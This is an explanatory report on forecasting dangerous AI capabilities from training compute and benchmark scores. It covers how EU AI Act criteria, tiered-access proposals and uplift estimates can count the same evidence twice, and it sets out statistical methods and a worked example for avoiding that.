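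Jin and colleagues' results for four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families fitted a chain in which general ability raises instruction following, which in turn raises mathematical ability. They tested the second link by fine-tuning models on instruction-following data. Mathematics scores rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed at 5% for Llama-3-8B and fell from 13% to 12% for Gemma-2-9B, which was not one of the original four. The experiment therefore supports the link only for the Qwen models. The first link is also uncertain, since Jin and colleagues report on their project page that it was less robust when they added two more base models.

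Holding the base model fixed makes sense for these questions, but it makes the effect of pretraining compute impossible to estimate, because the choice of base model is largely the treatment being studied. For example, all models fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B share the same pretraining compute, so comparing them can't show what more compute would have done.

Jin and colleagues therefore analyzed compute separately, by comparing different base models. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating scores on BIG-Bench Hard to log pretraining compute, with an added term for whether a model had been fine-tuned. The fit explained 57% of the variation, and they concluded that pretraining compute largely determines general ability. This analysis also avoids overcontrol bias, but it does not hold developer or release date fixed, so some of the apparent effect of compute may come from the better methods of developers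 who could afford more of it.

A coefficient from such a fit may not measure an effect, as the fine-tuning term shows. When the researchers compared instruction-tuned models with their own base models, accuracy rose in three of four cases, by an average of 3 percentage points over all four. Yet the fine-tuning coefficient was −1.7 points, which, read as an effect, would mean that fine-tuning slightly lowers scores on BIG-Bench Hard. The two groups in the fit probably contained different mixtures of base models and fine-tuning methods. Comparing each tuned model with its own base model removes the difference in base models.

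### Using scores and compute for prediction

A forecaster can still use scores and compute together to predict D. *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (Detommaso, Brückner and colleagues, 2021) uses raincoats to illustrate the difference between prediction and causation. If many people outside are wearing raincoats, the streets are probably wet, but putting on a raincoat does not make a street wet. Similarly, the formula D = 0.7B − 0.3C predicts all four models in the earlier example exactly, although −0.3 is not the effect of compute. The negative weight is useful for forecasting because a model with an ordinary score and little compute was probably efficient, and so more dangerous.

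The same formula can also give the total effect of compute if we let the score change. One more unit of log compute raises the score by 1, so D changes by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.4. In the simple model with a reliability of 0.8, the weights are 0.67 on the score and 0.23 on compute. One more unit of compute raises the score by 0.7, so the total effect is 0.67 × 0.7 + 0.23 = 0.70. This works in both examples because compute is unrelated to the other causes of D.

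Detommaso and colleagues also warn that a prediction can fail when the population changes. In a windy region, for instance, people may wear raincoats on sunny days. A limit on compute could cause such a change by leading developers to put more effort into data and post-training. Models would then differ more in efficiency and less in compute, so a forecaster would need to re-estimate the weights from models trained under the limit.

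## How do official rules and expert judgements combine inputs with test results?

The European Union's AI Act lists both training inputs and test results among its criteria for identifying risky models but gives them no weights. Whether officials count the same evidence twice therefore depends on how they combine the two, which they could do in four ways.

| Way of combining evidence | How it works | Can it count evidence twice? |
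|---|---|---|
| Adding points | Each indicator adds to a total, and a high total leads to action | Yes, if officials set the points for each indicator separately |
| Taking the highest indicator | The most worrying indicator decides the outcome | No, but each indicator can add false alarms |
| Using one measure to trigger another | A cheap measure decides which models take a better test | Not if the decision then depends on the test |
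| Overall judgement | Officials consider everything and form a view | Yes, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it has happened |

### The criteria in Annex XIII

The AI Act gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models, reporting serious incidents and keeping them secure. The law presumes that a model is capable enough for this category if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also designate a model after considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that designation can cover models that may pose systemic risks below the compute threshold.

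Annex XIII has seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- training compute, which officials may also infer from cost, training time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses there have access
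- the number of registered end users

Compute, model size and training data overlap heavily. Compute is roughly 6 times parameters times tokens, so any one of these figures can usually be calculated from the other two. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use this relationship to justify one compute threshold instead of separate thresholds for model size and data. Parameters and data can still add information, because compute does not reflect the quality of the data, and some models use only part of their parameters for each token. Benchmark scores also overlap with all three inputs, because the inputs helped to produce the scores.

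The last two criteria measure how many people a model could affect. An official can justifiably count them in addition to capability, because the same dangerous ability may do more harm if more people have access to it. But it would be a mistake to treat a model's popularity as further evidence of its ability after seeing its test results.

Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance sets out how officials should allow for these overlaps. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for "an overall assessment of the criteria". The guidelines' section on designation explains when the Commission can designate a model and when the developer's duties begin, but doesn't assign weights to the criteria. The AI Act Service Desk also advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive", which suggests that a single criterion may sometimes determine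 the outcome.

More detailed rules may not come soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for 2026 but the systemic-risk criteria as a lower priority.

### Adding points

Suppose an official turned the first three criteria into a points system, with the same weight w on the logarithms of parameters (N), tokens (T) and compute (C). Since log C = log 6 + log N + log T, the total would be

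w log N + w log T + w log(compute) = 2w log(compute) − w log 6

Compute would have twice the weight the official intended, and the total would rank models in the same order as compute alone. If the official then added points for a high benchmark score without reducing the other points, part of the effect of compute would be counted again.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) avoids double counting by leaving inputs out. The report, written for the Commission's research centre, uses the first principal component of benchmark scores, following the method of Ruan and colleagues. Its example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks, with scores from 0 to 1. To find a model's total, the regulator would multiply each score by its weight, add the results and subtract 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond,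 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH Level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval, a programming test.

The regulator would choose a reference model and treat any model with an equal or higher score as having high-impact capabilities. In the example, the reference model is GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

This formula cannot count compute twice, but it can give one ability too much weight, because principal component analysis gives more weight to an ability that several benchmarks measure. Suppose that every pair of the four benchmarks has a correlation of 0.73. Each benchmark then gets a quarter of the weight once the scores are on a common scale. If the regulator added an exact copy of one benchmark and recalculated the component, the two would together get 42% of the weight.

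Counting a benchmark twice in the formula would favour models that are good at it. Unlike multiplying the odds again for each high score, this would not make every model look more dangerous, because the regulator would use the same new formula to calculate the reference model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend choosing benchmarks that are as diverse as possible, which would reduce the problem.

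### Taking the highest indicator

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers of access to AI systems, from openly available to tightly controlled. An assessor would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in the field where people use it, and its intended use and safety record. The system would then go into the highest tier that any of the four ratings indicated:

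tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, consequence tier, use and safety tier)

Repeated evidence doesn't change the result under this rule. If two ratings are both tier 3, the result is tier 3, whether they reflect two separate facts or the same fact twice.

However, one mistaken rating is enough for this rule to restrict a harmless system. Suppose each of the four ratings wrongly puts 5% of harmless systems in the top tier. If the errors are independent, the rule will restrict 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of harmless systems. If all four ratings are wrong about the same systems, it will restrict only 5%. Overlap between indicators therefore reduces false alarms under this rule, although it leads to double counting when an official adds points.

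In the invented population of 2,000 models, 200 would pass the dangerous-capability test. A regulator must decide which models to restrict before anyone runs that test, using compute and benchmark scores as the two indicators.

| Models the regulator restricts | Number restricted | Dangerous models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High compute | 325 | 100 | 225 |
| High score | 300 | 120 | 180 |
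| Either one high (highest indicator) | 385 | 124 | 261 |
| Both high | 240 | 96 | 144 |

Adding compute to a rule based on scores restricts 85 more models, of which four are dangerous and 81 are false alarms. Compute gives no reason to single out these 85, because in this population it adds no information about danger once the score is known. Low-scoring models with little compute are just as likely to be dangerous, at 4.7%. Restricting the 85 could be worthwhile if missing a dangerous model were more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but the same reasoning would justify restricting every model in the population. With a real score, which contains errors, the models added by using compute would probably include a larger share of dangerous ones.

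The proposal warns against locking down systems that pose little risk, but it does not estimate how often the highest-indicator rule would do so. In the capability rating, compute is "a floor, not a ceiling", so a poor benchmark score could not lower a large model's tier below the floor set by its compute. The proposal also says that dangerous-capability tests should carry the most weight in deciding between the top two tiers. It gives no rule for a model that has enough compute for the top tier but does badly on those tests.

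### Using compute to decide which models to test

A regulator can use compute without counting it twice by using it only to choose which models to test, then deciding what to do with each tested model based on its test result. In the invented population, a regulator who tested only the high-compute models would run 325 tests and find 100 of the 200 dangerous models. The other 100 have low compute and would go untested.

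Someone who forecasts from the results can repeat the error. Of the 325 models tested, 31% pass. A forecaster who uses this pass rate as the starting estimate for the next high-compute model has already taken its compute into account. Multiplying the odds by 4 again for high compute would raise the forecast from 31% to 64%.

The EU's compute threshold serves mainly to trigger a notification to the European Commission. According to the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total training compute before they begin the main pretraining run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. A benchmark score could not be used at this stage because the model does not exist yet.

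Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. When EU lawmakers drafted the Act, pretraining used 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more of it reliably produced a more capable model. Later methods changed this. OpenAI probably built o1-high from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute, mainly by training it to reason through problems. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, partly because it also used more computation when answering. A model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain could get similar extra training and stay below the EU threshold.

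Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", but regulators typically count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Training compute also doesn't reflect the tools that people later connect to a model, such as a web browser or programming software.

The same writers still see a use for compute thresholds. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies. A threshold can therefore pick out models that deserve scrutiny, even if it predicts their capabilities poorly. The criticism matters much more for forecasters who use compute to judge how dangerous a model is than for regulators who use it to decide which models to examine.

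An outdated threshold can cover too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. On 27 July 2026, the threshold in the law was still 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

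### When a developer contests the presumption

The EU procedure can double count compute when a developer argues that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The developer can support this argument with benchmark results. Under the European Commission's guidelines, officials will then consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, other influences on its capabilities, and its actual or forecast benchmark scores. They therefore consider the compute that triggered the procedure again, alongside scores that already partly reflect it.

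Considering both inputs and test results can be correct, because a disappointing score may be partly bad luck. In the simple model with a benchmark reliability of 0.8, an AI model with log compute two standard deviations above average but only an average score gets a capability estimate of 0.46 from the joint formula, which is somewhat above average. An official who added the separate estimates would get 1.40 from compute plus 0 from the score. This total is the same as the estimate from compute alone, so the test result would have changed nothing.

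Developers can submit forecast scores before training is complete, and the guidelines mention forecasts based on scaling analyses. If a developer puts its planned compute into a standard industry curve, the resulting score adds no information beyond the compute figure. A forecast from a curve based on the developer's own smaller models also contains information about how well its training methods work. Officials would need to know which method the developer used before deciding how much weight to give the forecast.

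Under the guidelines, the developer bears the burden of proof and must provide arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. This could be a reasonable way to guard against missed dangers. A demanding standard of proof reflects a choice about which mistakes are worse, and officials can apply one without overstating the strength of the evidence.

### Tests that trigger further tests

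A benchmark score can also trigger further testing. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes giving every general-purpose model relatively cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a threshold, and those intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would then get more expensive tests of specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks.

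This saves money without counting general capability twice, as long as the decision about each danger depends on the later test. But Vanschoren also wants the final classification to combine general capability with the harmful tendencies that the safety tests reveal, and gives no formula for combining them. A model that knows a lot of science would probably do well on both a general science benchmark and a test of hazardous biology. A regulator who treated the two results as independent reasons for concern would count much of that knowledge twice.

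Running tests in sequence can also miss capable models. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest running the other benchmarks only on models that score at least 65% on MMLU-Pro. Suppose a model would score 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA Diamond, 80% on MATH Level 5 and 95% on HumanEval. Its total under their formula would be 2.10, more than twice GPT-4o's 0.99, but the regulator would exclude it after the first test. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their percentages illustrative, and a lower cut-off would miss fewer models.

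AI companies also use triggers in their safety frameworks, which are their published plans for managing dangerous capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between 2023 and 2025. In each version, a model that reaches a certain level of capability triggers stronger security and limits on deployment. Compute alone cannot trigger these measures. But someone still has to judge whether a model has reached that level, and if the tests are inconclusive and they turn to general benchmark scores and compute for support, they could count evidence twice.

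### Predicting harmful uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that dangerous-capability testing should measure uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools such as search engines allow. They define the uplift ratio as

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

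A ratio of 2 means that people did twice as well with the AI model. Large studies of this kind can take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores:

U = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would fit the β weights to models that have already been through human trials. The formula would then give a quick estimate for each minor new version. Developers would run new human trials, which are a better test, only as spot checks or when the estimate passed a set limit.

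Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted the formula, and the studies they review contain too little data to do it well. Only three models have uplift figures for the task of reconstructing a virus: 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. A formula with a constant and two benchmark weights would fit three figures perfectly with almost any two benchmarks, so a good fit would not be evidence that the formula is right.

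The figures are also noisy. The study Anthropic published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet measured an uplift of 2.1 on drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. A later Anthropic study of the same kind of task measured 1.5 for the same model. That difference of 0.6 is nearly as large as the 0.8 between Claude Opus 4 (2.5) and Claude Sonnet 4 (1.7) in the later study.

To show that the formula works, researchers would have to predict the uplift of later models before running the trials, and do better than a simple guess such as the previous model's uplift. Accuracy would matter most near the level of uplift that would cause concern. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of such a level, but the highest figure in the studies they review is 2.5, so the formula would have to work well beyond the range of its data. It also cannot handle a task that nobody can do without AI, because U is then infinite.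 Vaccaro and colleagues consider these the cases that need the most scrutiny.

The human trials have to be valid as well. Researchers cannot ask people to make a weapon, so they use safer substitute tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that performance on a substitute should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. Their appendix, however, recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the substitute and uplift on the real task, which would explain about 6% of the variation. Even if benchmark scores perfectly predicted uplift on such a substitute, they could therefore predict uplift on the real task very poorly.

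Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest forecasting tools that use public descriptions of AI systems alongside their benchmark scores. If those descriptions included compute, fitting all the weights together would normally avoid double counting, but would require many more trials. Officials could still double count afterwards if they treated a high benchmark score and a high predicted uplift as separate evidence, because the formula calculates the uplift from the scores.

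### Overall judgement

The "overall assessment" in the AI Act leaves officials to allow for overlapping evidence using their own judgement, which many people do badly. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested this by asking participants to estimate an unknown number from several computer-generated signals, with higher earnings for accurate answers. One group saw four independent signals. The other saw the first signal and three messages, each averaging the first signal with one of the other three. These participants knew how the computers had produced the messages, so they could work out all four original signals.

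Suppose the original signals are 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best estimate is their average, 7.75. A participant in the second group sees 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, and would get 9.88 by averaging them. The first signal is part of every message, so it has 62.5% of the weight in that answer instead of 25%.

Many participants in the second group did not allow for the overlap, though others did. Most could do the arithmetic but approached the problem in the wrong way. Their estimates improved greatly when the researchers drew their attention to the independent signals behind the messages.

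Training compute has a similar place among the criteria in Annex XIII. It is nearly the product of two others, model size and the amount of training data, and it affects the benchmark scores. The officials' task is harder than the participants' because no exact formula connects compute to benchmark scores, but officials have more time and can use statistical software. The experiment suggests that they should at least write down which criteria share a source before they weigh them.

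No published study appears to have measured how often people double count when they forecast AI capabilities. Shao and colleagues tested how language models combine overlapping reports, but the reports were not about AI. Double counting is also hard to detect in ordinary surveys of experts on dangerous capabilities, because a high forecast could also come from private information or a more pessimistic view of AI. To tell these apart, researchers would need to control what evidence each expert saw.

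Researchers could test for double counting by randomly dividing forecasters into three groups and asking them for forecasts about models whose test results the researchers already knew. One group would see each model's compute, another its benchmark scores, and the third both. For a model from the invented population with high compute and a high score, the correct forecast would be 31% for the group that saw only compute and 40% for the other two. If the group that saw only the score averaged 40% but the group that saw both averaged 60%, forecasters would be counting compute twice. With real models, the researchers would first have to estimate how much compute tells forecasters beyond what the scores do, because some of the increase might be justified.

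## How can a forecast use both kinds of evidence without counting twice?

A forecaster can combine training inputs and benchmark scores without double counting by estimating their weights together, or by using a model of capability in which each fact enters only once. The forecaster then needs to check that including the training inputs improves forecasts for AI models not used in the fitting.

### The procedure

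1. State the aim. The steps below are for predicting what a model can do. To estimate what more compute would change, leave out the finished model's scores. Name a specific target, such as passing a particular test, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.
2. Draw a diagram of what affects what, and note where each figure came from. Remove any compute figure that someone inferred from the scores, and any index that includes the target.
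3. List what the forecaster will know at the time of the forecast, and restrict the past data in the same way. If the forecast is due on release day, a method that relies on scores published three months later will look better in testing than it can be in use.
4. Fit the weights on scores and inputs jointly.
5. Fit the forecast again without the inputs, and compare the two versions' errors on unseen models.

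The scores used in the third step should depend on the danger being forecast. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting biological risk from tests of instruction following and graduate-level biology, and hacking risk from tests of coding and exploit writing. With few models to learn from, it is better to choose two or three relevant scores in advance than to select them from thirty by how well they fit the data.

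### Three designs

| Design | What it needs | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint regression | Inputs, scores and danger results for the same models | Many tested models with similar data | Unstable weights in small samples |
| Latent-variable model | An estimate of how reliable each score is | Models with different or missing scores | Wrong assumptions about measurement error |
| Chain from inputs to capability to danger | Data for each link | Models that nobody has trained yet | Errors that build up along the chain |

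Joint regression is the simplest. For a pass-or-fail test, the forecaster fits

log odds of passing = b₀ + b₁B + b₂C

to past models.

A latent-variable model first forecasts capability from compute, then revises the forecast when scores arrive, as in the running example. With a reliability of 0.8, this gives weights of 0.67 on the score and 0.23 on compute, the same as in a joint regression with unlimited data. The two methods differ when some AI models have more scores than others. Compute should get a weight of 0.23 for an AI model with one benchmark result, but only 0.08 for one with four equally reliable results. A latent-variable model makes this adjustment automatically, while an ordinary regression uses the same weights for every AI model.

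Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind from 285 AI models and 12 benchmarks in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. For each skill, it uses the same kind of equation as Polo and colleagues, with parameters, tokens and a constant for each model family, called the family term. The family term starts with a normal distribution around zero, which is updated using the family's scores. Kearns's model also uses size to estimate capability, but has no family term.

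Total compute may be too crude an input because the fitted weights on parameters and tokens differ between skills. Mathematical skill depended more on tokens (0.77) than on parameters (0.43), while common-sense reasoning depended more on parameters (0.84) than on tokens (0.38).

Cai and colleagues also calculated 95% prediction intervals for large models left out of the fitting, such as Llama 3 70B, and nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. However, the fitting data included smaller models from the same families, so the test shows how well the method predicts scores for a larger version of a known model, not for a model from a new family.

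Their equation has no term for one training run going better or worse than the rest of its family. If a model scores unexpectedly low, the method must treat the result as noise or lower its estimate for the whole family. A forecaster who has scores for the model in question should add a term for that model alone, like u in the running example.

For a model that has not been trained yet, a forecast can use only the chain. Polo and colleagues used such a chain to predict how well Llama 3 70B would write code. They predicted its skills from its size, its training data and the results of smaller models in the same family, then used other models' results to convert those skills into a coding score. The prediction was reasonably accurate. For a benchmark of agent tasks, they had to drop the term for model family to avoid overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the data).

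Predicting the benchmark score from compute, and then D from the predicted score, can give a wrong forecast even when both steps look correct. In the running example, the first step gives a score of 0.7C. The second multiplies the score by 0.8, because a high observed score is partly luck. The result is 0.56C, but the correct forecast is 0.7C, because a predicted score contains no luck to discount. For a model with C = 2, the forecast is 1.12 instead of 1.40. The forecaster can correct the error by dividing the result by the score's reliability, 0.8, or largely avoid it by averaging scores from many benchmarks.

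The forecaster also has to carry the uncertainty from each step of the chain into the next. In the earlier example of a limit on compute, models at the limit had an expected capability of half the danger threshold, but 16% of them exceeded it. Once the planned model has benchmark scores, the forecaster should use them to update the chain's estimate of capability, not count them as a separate reason for concern.

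### Removing the part of compute that scores predict

An analyst worried about double counting may subtract from compute the part that the scores predict and use only the remainder, called the residual. In a joint regression, this corrects nothing because the forecasts stay the same. The running example's joint formula appeared earlier with compute itself and with its residual, C − 0.56B, and the coefficient on either one is 0.23. Only the score's coefficient changes, from 0.67 to 0.80, because it now includes the credit that the two predictors share.

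This is an example of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) traces to papers from 1933 and 1963. According to the theorem, a predictor's coefficient in a least-squares regression equals the coefficient on its residual, the part that the other predictors can't explain. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that the analyst must take the residual of the predictor but doesn't have to take the residual of the outcome.

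Replacing compute with its residual does not make the estimate more precise either. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) proves that the standard errors also match, though one common version needs a correction for the number of estimated coefficients. These results are algebraic and hold for any data. Software may report that the predictors are no longer correlated, but the residual also varies less than compute did, which makes its coefficient harder to estimate.

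Someone who combines separate slopes by hand can add the residual's slope to the score's slope without counting twice what compute and the score have in common. If the residual is zero for every model, the values in the compute column were inferred by converting the scores.

### Which models to hold out

The fifth step requires models that are new in the same way as the model being forecast. A random split rarely provides such models because it puts some members of a model family in the fitting data and others in the test data.

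*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the Qwen-2.5-7B family alone, many of them fine-tuned or merged from others. These models share nearly all their pretraining compute, so they provide almost no evidence about the effect of compute on scores. But they make a forecasting method look accurate if it can identify a related model and copy its score.

*Annotation-free prediction of microbial dioxygen utilization* measures how well one can predict whether a microbe uses oxygen by copying the answer from a random relative. This was very accurate when the data included close relatives, but the method could make no prediction without them.

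A random split particularly favours the larger of two forecasting models, the one with more predictors or more flexibility. Parameter count and compute can reveal which family an AI model belongs to. In the running example, the score leaves an unexplained variance of 0.200, and compute legitimately reduces it to 0.168. Suppose AI models in the same family share 0.100 of what remains because they have the same data and methods. A flexible forecasting model could learn each family's shared part from the members in the fitting data, then use compute to recognise the family. Its error could then fall to 0.068, an apparent improvement of 66%, but on a new family the improvement would be at most 16%.

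*Refnd* (2026) found this pattern in predictions of how strongly small proteins act against microbes. Under a random split, a neural network's predictions correlated at 0.66 with the true values, compared with 0.60 for a linear model. When a stricter split separated related proteins, both correlations fell to about 0.51, and the linear model was slightly ahead.

Forecasters should therefore hold out whole model families. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) did this when testing ways to estimate a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. The best method stayed the best on new families, but its confidence interval overlapped with those of some other methods. The held-out families ranged from 19 to 59 models, so anyone running such a test should average the errors within each family before averaging across families, or the largest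 family will dominate the result.

A model's name does not always show which family it belongs to. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared models' parameters and found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. A forecaster who grouped models by developer would have put these two in different families.

Release dates also matter. If the fitting data include models from 2026 and the test data include models from 2025, the forecast benefits from information about later improvements in training methods. *Trusting our machines*, a guide to machine learning for single-molecule experiments, calls it nonsensical to test a method by predicting the past from the future.

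A forecaster can meet both requirements by picking a date, fitting both forecasts to models released before it, and testing them on families that first appeared afterwards. Moving the date forward and repeating the test gives more results. Any data preparation, such as calculating principal components or filling in missing scores, should use only the earlier models. Ruan and colleagues followed this rule in their main tests.

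The exception is when the real forecast concerns the next model in a known family. The earlier members then belong in the fitting data, because the forecaster will have them. Close copies of the target model still have to be left out. When Cai and colleagues predicted the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B, for instance, they removed the base version and everything derived from it.

### How little a small sample can settle

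In the running example the true weight on compute is 0.23. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimated weight, is roughly

√(unexplained variance in D / (number of models × variance of compute's residual))

The table assumes that the dangerous-capability test measures θ perfectly, so the unexplained variance is only 0.168. The residual's variance is 0.608. The last two columns show the average squared error on new models when the forecaster has to estimate the weights from the sample.

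| Models in the sample | Standard error of compute's weight | Error, score only | Error, score and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 77 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

With 20 models, a typical 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from −0.02 to 0.48, so a forecaster could not rule out that compute adds nothing or that it deserves twice its true weight. With seven, the number of systems for which Costa found both a compute figure and a task horizon, the interval runs from −0.32 to 0.78. Even that interval is too narrow, because the formula works poorly in such small samples. The standard error is closer to 0.30 when averaged over many samples of seven.

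The first row also shows that adding a useful predictor can make a forecast worse. Compute is informative here, but with only seven models, the error in estimating its weight adds more forecast error than the information removes. Including compute starts to improve the forecast at about 10 models, or about 40 if the dangerous-capability test had noise with the same variance as θ. A forecaster with too few models should take compute's weight from theory or a larger dataset, or leave compute out.

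Models from the same family reduce the effective sample further. Suppose 20 models come from five families of four, and models in the same family have a correlation of 0.5 both in their forecast errors and in the part of compute that scores do not predict. The variance of compute's weight then rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, so the 20 models provide about as much information as 11 unrelated ones. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual ability, accounts for this by giving each family its own starting level and its own slope for model size. The paper explains that the confidence intervals would be too narrow without those terms.

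The formula also shows what happens when scores and compute rise together. If their correlation is r, the variance of each weight is larger by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

than it would be if they were uncorrelated. Statisticians call this the variance inflation factor. In the running example r is 0.63 and the factor is 1.6. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 5.3, which makes the standard error 2.3 times as large. With the same unexplained variance, 20 models would then determine compute's weight about as poorly as seven do in the table. Within a single family, where log compute often explains over 90% of the variation in general capability, the factor can exceed 10.

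High correlation between score and compute reduces the certainty of forecasts much less for ordinary models than for unusually efficient ones. When two predictors on the same scale have a correlation of 0.9, the data determine the sum of their weights well and the difference poorly. The estimate of the difference has 19 times the variance of the estimate of the sum. The forecast for a model equally far above average in score and compute depends only on the sum, so it is fairly certain. The forecast for a model with a high score and little compute depends on the difference, so forecasts are least certain for these efficient models, where the choice between compute and scores also matters most.

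Combining old and new versions of a test can enlarge the sample, but it requires an uncertain estimate of how scores on the two versions relate. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with two versions of its task-horizon test. In the best fit, a doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, but the data were consistent with anything from 2.03-fold to 2.6-fold. Reliably detecting a 10% difference between the two versions' logarithmic scales would take about 31 systems measured on both.

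### Penalties and averages

Penalised regression makes weights more stable by discouraging large ones. Ridge regression, a common form, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. When scores and compute are highly correlated, the data poorly determine the difference between their weights, and ridge mostly shrinks that difference. This often improves forecasts from small samples, but because the penalty pulls the weights together, equal weights aren't evidence that scores and compute matter equally. Another form, the lasso, can set a weight to exactly zero. If it drops compute, the score may only have been a slightly better predictor in this sample.

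A forecaster with good outside evidence can penalise departures from expected weights, such as 0.67 and 0.23, instead of departures from zero. The estimates then stay close to those weights when data are scarce and move away from them as evidence accumulates. The forecaster should choose the strength of the penalty by testing on held-out families, since a random split tends to favour too weak a penalty. No penalty can correct for a target that leaked into the predictors, a missing skill, or compute figures calculated from scores.

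Forecast averaging is a cruder remedy. The forecaster makes one estimate from scores and another from compute, then takes a weighted average. The result can never be more extreme than both estimates, so averaging prevents the exaggerated forecasts that come from adding. The table compares the methods in the running example, assuming the forecaster knows the correct weights.

| Method | Average squared error |
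|---|---|
| Add the two separate estimates | 0.494 |
| Average them equally | 0.229 |
| Use the score alone | 0.200 |
| Average them with the best weights (19% on compute) | 0.181 |
| Joint formula | 0.168 |

Averaging the two estimates equally is much safer than adding them, but here it is worse than ignoring compute. Even the best average is worse than the joint formula, because two pieces of evidence together sometimes justify a more extreme conclusion than either does alone. For a model with C = 2 and B = 2, the score alone gives 1.60 and compute alone gives 1.40, but the correct joint estimate is 1.80, which is higher than any average of the two.

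Averaging is more useful for combining different forecasting methods, such as a joint regression and a latent-variable model, when nobody knows which has the better assumptions. Their separate errors can partly cancel, but any error they share, such as one caused by using the same faulty benchmark, will remain.

### A worked forecast

A hypothetical model has log compute two standard deviations above average, according to its developer. Its benchmark score is 0.6, well below the 1.4 that its compute would predict. We want to predict whether it will pass a dangerous-capability test, and we assume that models pass if their capability exceeds 1.4, which is true of about 8% of models. In the causal diagram, compute (C) affects capability (θ), which affects both the benchmark score (B) and the dangerous-capability test result (D). The compute figure comes from the training run, and both it and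 the benchmark score are already available.

Nobody has run the dangerous-capability test on this model, and too few other models have results to fit a regression. The forecaster therefore uses a latent-variable model with a = 0.7, taken from older models. The benchmark's reliability is still uncertain. The evaluator reports 0.8, but that figure comes from a broad set of models tested under the same conditions, while this model's score comes from the developer's own run with different prompts. The forecaster therefore repeats the calculation with a reliability of 0.5.

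At a reliability of 0.8, the estimate is 0.67 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 2 = 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The threshold is 1.31 standard deviations above the estimate, which gives a 9.5% chance of passing. At a reliability of 0.5, the weights change to 0.34 and 0.46, the estimate rises to 1.13 and the standard deviation rises to 0.58, which gives a 32% chance of passing.

| Chance of passing | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.5 |
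|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 50% | 50% |
| Score only | 2% | 6% |
| Score and compute | 9.5% | 32% |
| Score and compute, if the model used a third as much compute | 6% | 20% |
| Score and compute, if a is 0.5 | 5% | 19% |

Someone who added the separate estimates at a reliability of 0.8 would get 0.48 + 1.40 = 1.88. That is above the threshold, so they would expect the model to pass, although its disappointing score is a good reason to expect it to fail.

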